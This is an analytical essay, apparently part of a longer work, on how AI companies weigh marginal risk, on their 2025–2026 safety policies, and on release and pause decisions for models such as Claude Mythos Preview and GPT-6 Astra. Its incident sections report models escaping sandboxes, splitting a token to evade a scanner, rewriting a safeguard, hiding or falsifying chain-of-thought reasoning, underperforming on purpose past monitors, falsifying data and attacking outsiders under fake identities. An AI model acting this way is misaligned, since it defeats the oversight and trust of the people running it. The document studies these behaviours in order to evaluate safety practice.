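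Whether the risks from rival companies' models add up depends on the kind of risk. For a second model to add no risk of misuse, a terrorist who could already get help from a rival's model must know about that model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more harm together. Accidents such as bad health advice increase with the number of people who use a risky model, although the total need not rise if a company's new users all come from an equally risky competitor.

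The argument is weakest for loss of control. If two agents each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, and with ten agents it is 9.6%. Agents built in similar ways might fail for the same reason, which would keep the total nearer 1%. But escaped agents might also exchange code or strategies, which the brief suggests could make them harder to control than any one of them alone. For an automated researcher, a laboratory should therefore start from the lower row of the table and move to the upper one only with good evidence.

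Even when all four premises are true, marginal risks can be a poor guide to responsibility. The brief gives the example of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would hold every owner liable, since otherwise nobody would be held responsible for the harm they caused together. Similarly, if five AI companies create completely overlapping agents, the marginal harm from each is zero, but the expected harm from all of them is still 10.

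### Which baseline

A competitor's model is only one possible baseline. Williams and colleagues also list a person's unaided performance, the company's own previous model, and the state of the world at some earlier date. A baseline from an earlier date has the advantage of staying fixed. If the baseline is whatever rivals have already released, the least careful company sets it, and each new release can raise it further.

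The brief compares the gradual version of this to a frog that does not notice its water heating up. Suppose ten companies each raise the chance of the large loss by 0.1 percentage points, and each ignores the increase as too small to matter. Together they raise the chance by 1 percentage point, which is an expected loss of 10. A company would avoid this mistake if it weighed its own share, an expected loss of 1, against the benefit it added. The laboratory that created 200 agents made a similar mistake by ignoring small probabilities.

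Regulators in other industries seldom accept a competitor as the baseline. An airline would be unlikely to persuade its regulator to relax a safety rule by arguing that another airline had killed more passengers. Biologists sometimes argue that one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus adds little risk, but they work under strict rules that AI companies do not face.

### What the companies' policies require

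Companies' safety policies contain two kinds of rule. A threshold rule forbids an action when the danger passes some level, whatever the benefit, while a weighing rule compares the danger with the benefit. A principal that limited q to 0.4% would refuse version B, where q is 1%, however good the agent's prospects were. A principal that weighed the danger against the benefit would create the agent if the chance of the benefit rose from 5% to above 11%.

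Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) relied mainly on thresholds. The company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower those safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The original 2023 policy had allowed something similar only in an "extreme emergency".

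In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced much of this with a weighing of benefits against costs. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still the latest on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). The policy's stated aim is for the benefits of Anthropic's models to exceed their costs from the perspective of the world at large (Anthropic, 2026). Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that estimates the danger remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it.

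The policy has special rules for marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and defends going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' systems pose unavoidable risks too, it must use its report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays "a major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and tell the board and the trust afterwards. The policy does not define "a major role", so the strength of this check depends on who interprets it. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small,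 which partly answers the asbestos objection.

Anthropic will still keep at least its current protections on models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, regardless of what competitors do. For more dangerous capabilities, the policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company recommends that any developer whose AI systems could automate the work of a large research team make a strong argument that those systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic commits to requiring such an argument, and to delaying if necessary, only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. This commitment ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors that have or will soon have comparable models can show that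 they have contained the risk, Anthropic will at least match their precautions, again delaying if necessary.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy started with strong safeguards and let the company weaken them if rivals did not match them, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if Anthropic is clearly ahead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this will often be the case.

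The choice of baseline also affects when a threshold applies. The policy's test for novel weapons compares a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023, so competitors' later releases do not weaken it. One way to meet the test for automated research is for AI progress to reach double its usual rate, plausibly because of automation. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. An AI system could therefore do much of the work without crossing this part of the threshold if other sources of progress were declining at the same time.

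OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to what a model can do, but it has its own exception for rivals, which Williams and colleagues quote in full. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote. Yet the exception still allows OpenAI to treat a small increase in risk as no increase, and remaining more protective than the other developer ensures little safety if that developer is reckless.

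OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers loss of control, defined as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and divides models into three tiers by how autonomous and deceptive they could be. OpenAI will not deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level. The framework makes no exception for rivals. For biological and chemical weapons, it compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. But it gives no figure for an acceptable probability of disaster, and OpenAI uses "a holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a new tier. Someone making that judgment could let the benefits influence what seems acceptable without writing the comparison down.

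| Rule | Kind of rule | Effect of careless rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Threshold on risk | Company may lower its safeguards |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports since 2026 | Weighing of risk against benefit | Can help justify going ahead, with extra approval |
| Anthropic, current weapons protections | Threshold on capability | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Threshold on capability | Company may lower its safeguards, under conditions |
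| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Threshold on risk, applied by judgment | None stated |

Outsiders can check a threshold more easily than a weighing of risks against benefits, but a threshold gives a company an incentive not to conclude that its model has crossed it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for the rewrite, since crossing the old thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A weighing removes that incentive, but it also lets a company publish a report that describes a grave danger and then go ahead.

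### How reasonable choices raise the total risk

Two careful laboratories can both create agents even though each would prefer that neither did. Suppose both are considering version B with q at 1%, and the harms from their agents overlap. Each laboratory counts the whole harm but only the benefit from its own agent. If neither creates an agent, each gets 0. If only one does, it gets −6, and the other, which bears the harm without any benefit, gets −10. If both do, each gets −6. Each laboratory therefore does better by matching the other's choice. If each thinks the other is 90% likely to create an agent, both will create one. Both predictions will have been correct, but both laboratories will be worse off than if they had refused.

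Credible assurances could prevent this, because each laboratory would refuse if it thought the other was less than 60% likely to go ahead. Assurances would not be enough if each laboratory bore only a tenth of the harm, as in the earlier example of an AI company whose accidents mostly hurt outsiders. Creating the agent would then be worth 3 to a laboratory whatever the other did, while refusing would be worth 0 if the other also refused and −1 if it did not. Both laboratories would want to go ahead regardless of what they believed about each other, so somebody else would have to stop them.

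Qi models how the same pressure affects the timing of a release. Two identical firms begin developing an AI system at the same moment. The system becomes better and safer the longer they work on it, but with diminishing returns. Whoever releases first gets a larger share of the market, later income is worth less than earlier income, and neither firm counts the harm it does to others. In the worked example, the system's quality after time t is 1 − e^(−t), the harm from releasing it is the square of the shortfall from perfect quality, and a firm's profit is

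e^(−0.1t) × quality × market share,

where the first firm to release gets 70% of the market and the second gets 30%.

A firm without competitors would release at time 2.40, when quality reaches 91%. But if a rival plans to release then, a firm can take 70% of the market by releasing slightly sooner. The rival can reason the same way, so the release date moves earlier until releasing first earns no more than releasing second. That happens at time 0.38, when quality is 32%. A firm then earns about 0.215 whether it leads or waits until 2.40 and takes the smaller share. If both had waited and split the market equally, each would have earned 0.358, so the race harms the firms as well as everyone else.

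| Arrangement | First release | Quality at that time |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.38 | 32% |
| A tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 54% |
| Binding promises by both firms | 2.40 | 91% |
| A minimum standard of quality | 2.64 | 93% |

The best date for society is 2.64, and a minimum standard achieves it directly. A tax makes the firms count the harm but leaves the reward for being first in place. Both firms will ignore promises unless each can detect and punish a breach. More competition makes the race worse. If a third firm joined and the two followers shared the remaining 30%, the first release would move to about 0.17. Safety therefore conflicts with the usual aim of competition law.

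Two of the paper's other conclusions do not follow from its model. Qi concludes that both firms would release at 0.38, but a firm that released at the same time as its rival would earn only 0.153, less than it would get by waiting, so only one firm would rush. The paper also concludes that a compulsory waiting period between announcing a system and releasing it would make systems worse, because firms would stop development and announce sooner. But a waiting period that applies to both firms reduces all their profits in the same proportion, so it gives neither a reason to change its announcement date. The waiting period would delay release without changing quality.

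The main result, that the first release comes too early, still holds after these corrections. It depends more heavily on the assumption that quality and safety improve together. This assumption favors the industry so strongly that a single firm with no concern for safety would release at almost the ideal time. It suits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but an automated researcher may become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Extra months of development would then help only if the firm used them to work on safety. In the basic model, quality also rises on a known schedule, so firms never discover that a system is worse than they expected. The paper, which is labeled preliminary, treats Anthropic's change of policy in 2026 as direct confirmation of the model, but one company's decision that the model did not predict in advance is weak evidence for it.

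### Stopping alone

Anthropic answers calls to stop by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer study how to make it safe. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports the company's view that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. A joint pause would be hard to verify because training runs are, in Anthropic's words, "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). OpenAI has also argued against leaving the pace of AI to any one laboratory, but it concluded, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, that democratic governments should set the rules.

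This reply is stronger than the claim that a little more risk makes no difference, because it implies that the careful laboratory's presence makes the world safer. Suppose the rival in version B has a 2% chance of causing the large loss, twice the principal's. Refusing is then worth 0.9 × (5 − 20) = −13.5. If the principal's agent would replace the rival's, creating it is worth −6, an improvement of 7.5. But if the rival would create its agent anyway, and the benefits and harms overlap, the principal's agent makes the outcome worse by 1.5. Creating it is therefore better than refusing if it has more than about a 17% chance of replacing the rival's. If each agent adds its own harm, that threshold rises to 58%.

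Laboratories rarely displace one another so completely, and the releases of November 2025 suggest that they often operate alongside each other. Amodei relies more on influence, describing a "Race to the Top" in which recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then become interested in it. If such influence lowered the rival's chance of causing the large loss from 2% to 1.5%, it would be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, enough to change the answer when the harms overlap. The evidence for this influence is mostly Amodei's own experience, and as a chief executive he has a large stake in the conclusion. He also says that it works best for the leading company, which is the one that does most to speed up the others.

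Critics answer that a careful company can become less careful. A developer that matches the pace of its least careful rival, and accepts risks because the rival does, gradually loses the caution that made its presence valuable. Williams and Freund add that a pause would be a credible signal of danger and might prompt governments to act. A report that finds an unacceptable risk but still defends deployment would not have the same effect. They nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever keep its promise to pause. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise with an escape clause. This preference justifies dropping a promise the company does not intend to keep, but it does not show that going ahead is right.

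They also argued in March 2026 that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation to solve it. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called for binding rules under which the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed". By November, he was convinced that the industry had to slow down and proposed legislation to govern its pace, though he still rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Such rules would work like the minimum standard in the two-firm model, because a company that waited would no longer lose its place to one that did not.

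A laboratory can also limit what it releases without leaving the field. On November 30, 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). A company that does this gives up revenue but can continue its safety research and remain among the leading developers, so the fear of losing that research and position is a poor argument against pausing. However, a pause that covers only public release does less to reduce the dangers of internal use.

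## Release decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

AI companies have held back models before. In 2019, OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, because it feared that people would use the full version to produce misleading text. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made similar decisions about far more capable systems. We can ask which decision rules would have led to each choice, but we can't tell which rule the company used, because several rules would often have led to the same choice and a company's explanation may leave out commercial reasons.

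### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it wanted to give people who maintain important software time to repair it before models with similar skills became common.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured this skill. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of the institute's expert-level tasks on average, compared with 48.6% for Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then passed 71.4% and completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company's network in two of ten attempts.

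Anthropic could have released the model to everyone, kept it to itself, or chosen who received it. The same skill helps defenders and attackers, so choosing who receives the model can remove a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. In version B with q at 1%, a general release is worth −6. If a restricted release kept half of the expected benefit and removed 90% of the expected harm, it would be worth 2.5 − 1 − 1 = +0.5. A principal that maximizes expected value would then choose the restricted release.

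Minimax regret can also favour limited access, because limited access avoids both the largest missed benefit and the largest disaster. Anthropic's choice therefore fits at least two rules, and its stated reason is compatible with both. Under maximin, the company would have kept the model internal, because even a restricted release might bring no benefit, and a trusted organisation might leak or misuse the model.

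GPT-5.5's score suggests that the defenders' head start was short. The restriction could still have helped, since attackers can't use a flaw in June that defenders repaired in April. But one company's restraint could not have kept such skills rare for long, if that had been the purpose.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring, and they saw failures that the company's tests had missed.

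In one case, the model found a better training method while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the fewest steps. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, which the company uses for messaging, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the method on GitHub.

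OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The leak seems to have done no harm, and other people benefited from it. But OpenAI could not take the method back, and it could not have taken back a dangerous secret either.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the servers that ran an evaluation. A scanner detected an access token, a kind of password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it did this to get past the scanner. A monitor that looked at each action separately could have missed the plan.

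OpenAI could have continued with the existing controls, suspended access or abandoned the model. It suspended access and used the failures to write new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier episodes with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and as of July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

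This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The model may not repeat an unwanted action in a replay, and OpenAI did not say what proportion the monitor caught. The proportion could be above or below the 60% at which version B breaks even when q is 1%. OpenAI's definition of low severity was also generous. In one missed case, the model tried to kill every process it was allowed to kill on a machine, and failed only because the command timed out.

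Expected value can explain why OpenAI suspended access to the model and later restored it. If the failures raised a principal's estimate of q from 0.1% to 1%, the value of version B would fall from +3 to −6, and better safeguards could raise it again. The suspension also had option value, since OpenAI used the time to learn about the model. A principal following maximin would not have given staff access, either initially or after the suspension. A principal that ignored small probabilities might have allowed the first use, but could hardly have ignored the failures once they had happened.

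OpenAI concluded that companies should combine tests with limited use, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. That is right for failures a company can recover from. In a post on thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for suspending access and describing the problems in detail, but did not accept monitoring as a lasting answer to models that keep trying to escape their restrictions. His objection is good because a model's skill at evading a monitor may improve faster than the monitor does.

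### Delaying GPT-6 Astra

Some of OpenAI's agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking ExploitGym, a test made of hacking problems. GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased model, was not involved, but OpenAI was finding that it was even better at hacking.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber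 capabilities* (2026) said the company voluntarily told the administration that it would delay the release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, and *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that it restarted on August 28. Fortune (2026) described the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

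OpenAI has given differing accounts of how much the Hugging Face incident influenced its decisions. In its August 18 statement, it named the incident and Astra's skills as the two developments behind the changes. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its research systems. The incident evidently mattered, but it is hard to say whether Astra's test results alone would have led to the pause.

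OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives a clearer reason for the delay. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI applied this capability threshold on August 7, before it knew whether Astra had crossed it. This resembles the worst-case rule, since OpenAI acted on a possibility it could not rule out.

Expected value could also support the delay, even if the principal thought the danger unlikely. Suppose waiting for better controls reduces a plan's value by 0.2, while continuing without them brings an expected loss of 10 if the model is Critical and no loss otherwise. Waiting is then better whenever the chance that the model is Critical is above 2%. Even above that threshold, a principal could go ahead if it ignored every probability below 5% or considered only the most likely outcome.

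OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and wrote that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If monitoring reduced the expected benefit in version B by a fifth, from 5 to 4, a means of stopping the agent would have to work in 70% of harmful cases instead of 60%. A company that accepts such expense and delay is taking the danger seriously, but we can't tell from this how likely it thinks a disaster is, since its own policy may have left it little choice.

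### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, the company built another test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It also built an attack that escaped from a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

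Irregular, an outside company, found a similar improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had an average success rate of 59% on Irregular's simulated attacks, compared with 27% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular judged that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, compares its behaviour with Sol's.

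| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around another model's refusal to allow a command | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Severe flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
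| Showed awareness of being tested during the coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Controlled its written reasoning when told to | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first six rows favour Astra. A severe flag marked an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. For example, a user asked Astra to make an urgent change from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked the change, so Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception.

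The last two rows are a reason for caution about the others. AI companies monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do. A model that can control this text can also hide its intentions. In one example, OpenAI told Astra not to think about a history question in its written reasoning. Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered the question correctly. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test without getting caught, it could evade even monitors designed to detect deliberate underperformance. In another test, however, a monitor caught almost all of Astra's attempts at sabotage. This monitor saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, and OpenAI had set it to miss as little as possible.

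This problem affects the count of severe flags, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the coding tasks by judging the model's chain of thought. Astra had 53% fewer severe flags than Sol, but the same drop would appear if both models took severe actions equally often and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's and only 42% of Astra's. Nothing in the system card suggests so large a gap, and Astra also did better in tests that measured its actions. The improvement is therefore probably real, but severe actions may not have fallen by 53%.

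Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran the research task in which the models falsified data. It had only three days to work. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

The UK AI Security Institute's results were less favourable. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects outside the exercise. For instance, it created fake identities and made useful contributions so that the developers would trust it and accept malicious code. The whole environment was simulated, so nobody was harmed.

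According to the system card, Astra did this in 60 of 499 simulations (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clearer instructions therefore prevented most of the attacks, which should help careful users. But a principal can't list every action it would object to, so a model this capable needs to respect limits that nobody has thought to mention.

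Astra often considered whether the environment was a simulation and sometimes noticed genuine mistakes in it. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they are not real, the result is much weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The institute pointed out that in real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their limits. The institute was still running experiments to settle the question.

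OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute both tested whether Astra would attack something outside a hacking exercise. OpenAI's decoy test found no attacks, while the institute's simulation found them in 12% of cases. OpenAI had warned that its test covered only two planted services and was limited evidence about other tasks. On September 28, the institute added that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. These results show how much OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned overall depends on the choice of tests, though they do not refute it.

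### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI chose a staged release for Astra, though it could have postponed the release, kept the model for internal use, or offered only a version with weaker hacking skills. Most users received Astra with safeguards against misuse, and a small group of testers got access for advanced security work. The company planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Before the launch, OpenAI reported that in a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. It also added monitoring that could stop the model's actions, and warned users that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

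The company's stated reason was that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, but wrote that the alignment tests "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". The two kinds of evidence are not independent, which weakens this argument. Good results in alignment tests are less convincing when a model is better at hiding its reasoning and more aware of being tested.

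In the largest test, of 54,218 tasks, neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which was for behaviour that was part of a broader harmful plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, we could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 18,000. At that rate, a model that people used for 100 million tasks could still cause up to 5,500 such events. OpenAI also noted that the tasks came from its own staff, whose work differs from the public's.

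Expected value could justify the release if the benefits were large and the safeguards worked well. A threshold on the remaining risk, the rule closest to OpenAI's explanation, could also justify it. The worst-case rule would be harder to satisfy because, in version B, it requires the highest credible value of q to be below 0.4%, and neither OpenAI nor its outside testers published such a limit for a severe accident.

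A principal using maximin would have rejected the release, since nobody could rule out a disaster. One using minimax regret would have rejected it too, unless the largest possible missed benefit was greater than the largest possible loss. A cautious principal who squares probabilities could accept Astra more easily than version B, because squaring would hardly reduce the weight of almost certain benefits.

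The staged access fits the advice to expand a technology from its least harmful uses to its most harmful ones. It also fits a commercial strategy of selling most of the product while continuing to work on the rest. An outsider cannot tell from OpenAI's published reasons how much each motive mattered.

### Benefits without numbers

The documents about Astra give dozens of figures on its dangers, most to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. They describe its benefits, such as helping defenders find flaws before attackers do, mostly in words. They report how much better Astra is at some tasks, including health questions, but none estimates how many flaws defenders would repair, how much harm that would prevent, or how much of this benefit would be lost if the release were delayed by a month.

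Similarly, the long-running model showed it could do something valuable by solving an old mathematical problem, but OpenAI did not estimate what its staff lost while they could not use it. The closest thing to an estimate is the company's survey about trading computing power for agents, but that survey was about agents in general.

There are good reasons for this imbalance. A laboratory can run a test for dangerous behaviour thousands of times before a release, but most benefits depend on what users do with the model afterwards. People would also be suspicious of a company's estimate of its own model's benefits. And a company that uses a danger threshold to decide whether to release a model does not need to measure benefits.

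But checking whether a release was worth the risk requires estimates of both the harm and the benefit. If a company thinks that q is 0.2%, the expected harm in version B is 2, and the release is worthwhile only if the chance of the benefit is above 3%. Without a figure for the benefit, neither the company nor a critic can show whether the decision was right, even if the critic shows that the danger was greater than the company believed. Even a wide range for the benefits of an earlier release would help, because it would show how large they had to be to justify the decision.

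### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI cancelled another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was deceptive and acted beyond its authorisation. The company had explained in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that it takes deception seriously because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise and may also be more willing to put finishing a task ahead of safety.

Unauthorised actions and deception are worse together than either would be alone, because unauthorised actions create chances for harm and deception makes it less likely that anyone will notice in time. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of attempting something disastrous, and people fail to stop 20% of such attempts. Then q is 0.4%, and version B breaks even. If both figures doubled, q would be 1.6%, and the agent would be worth 4 − 16 = −12.

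OpenAI could have kept training the model, limited access to a few users or released it with closer monitoring. Those measures had been enough for the long-running model and for GPT-6 Astra. They are less promising for a deceptive model, because further training and monitoring both rely on finding out what the model really did.

The company also had less to lose by cancelling, because GPT-6 Astra was already available and users would miss only the improvement. If a new version raised the expected benefit by 1 and required no further loss of authority, it would be worth releasing only if it raised q by less than 0.1 percentage points. A company that cancels one model can still train another, but it may be unable to undo the effects of a release.

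Almost every rule could therefore have led to the cancellation. Expected value supports it if the added danger outweighs the improvement. Maximin and the worst-case rule support it because the existing model is a safer alternative. Under minimax regret, the principal should cancel a new version that could add at most 20 in benefits but might cause a loss of 1,000. A threshold on deception or unauthorised actions would give the same answer without any weighing. A principal would probably release such a model only if it ignored the danger as too improbable, expected an enormous benefit, or bore little of the harm itself. Because so many rules support cancelling, the decision is very poor evidence that OpenAI used any one of them.

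### Containment and review

OpenAI had another failure on September 20, despite the precautions it took in August. An internal research model got out of a restricted training environment by exploiting a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numeric addresses. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

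This second pause is easy to justify under expected value. A company that learns its method of stopping a model does not work should raise its estimate of the harm from every model that relies on that method. In version B with q at 1%, losing a safeguard that worked in 90% of harmful cases would lower the agent's value from +3 to −6. The company would have reason to pause even if the model had done nothing wrong after escaping.

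During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other industries where accidents can be deadly already use them. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. It called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a nuclear reactor.

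OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the process that the company now uses. It has three stages:

- During research, models train in sandboxes without live internet access, and the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers.
- During internal deployment, OpenAI tests a model's alignment and monitors closely how it behaves when staff use it.
- During external deployment, further safeguards protect against misuse by the public and against misaligned behaviour on a large scale.

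The company requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The first review can catch dangers of internal use that a single review before release would catch too late. The second adds less protection if it relies on the same tests as the first. The company has also introduced safety cases.

OpenAI can now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is a useful improvement after a kill switch failed, but a person or an automatic system must first give the order. Under the procedure described in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flagged a concern. Staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The two steps could take an hour, which is as long as the long-running model had needed to find a way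 out of its sandbox. Automatic stops can remove most of that delay for clear violations, such as a training job that reaches the internet, but people may still have to judge ambiguous cases.

Who conducts the reviews also matters. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and has formally requested a delay twice, which is some evidence that its oversight is more than a formality. But all of these people have responsibilities to the same company, and a safety case is a useful check only if the people reading it are willing to reject it.

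### Staff who doubt that release can be safe

Some people inside the companies think better reviews will not be enough. On November 24, the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for their monitors.

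The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the most advanced models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit only through particular products, for example in science or mathematics. Several employees said executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared the companies would put profits first.

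These accounts are anonymous, and we can't tell from them what proportion of the staff agrees. People who are worried may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the central complaint is consistent with OpenAI's own measurements, in which Astra was better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning and evading monitors. OpenAI wrote in the system card that if the trend continued in later models, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promised not to accept a decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but did not specify the limit.

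OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility begins during training. It pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic is right about internal use, especially if a model can help build its successors. But its reply weakens the case for the compromise that some of the sources favoured, since a model that is too dangerous to release may also be too dangerous for staff to use.

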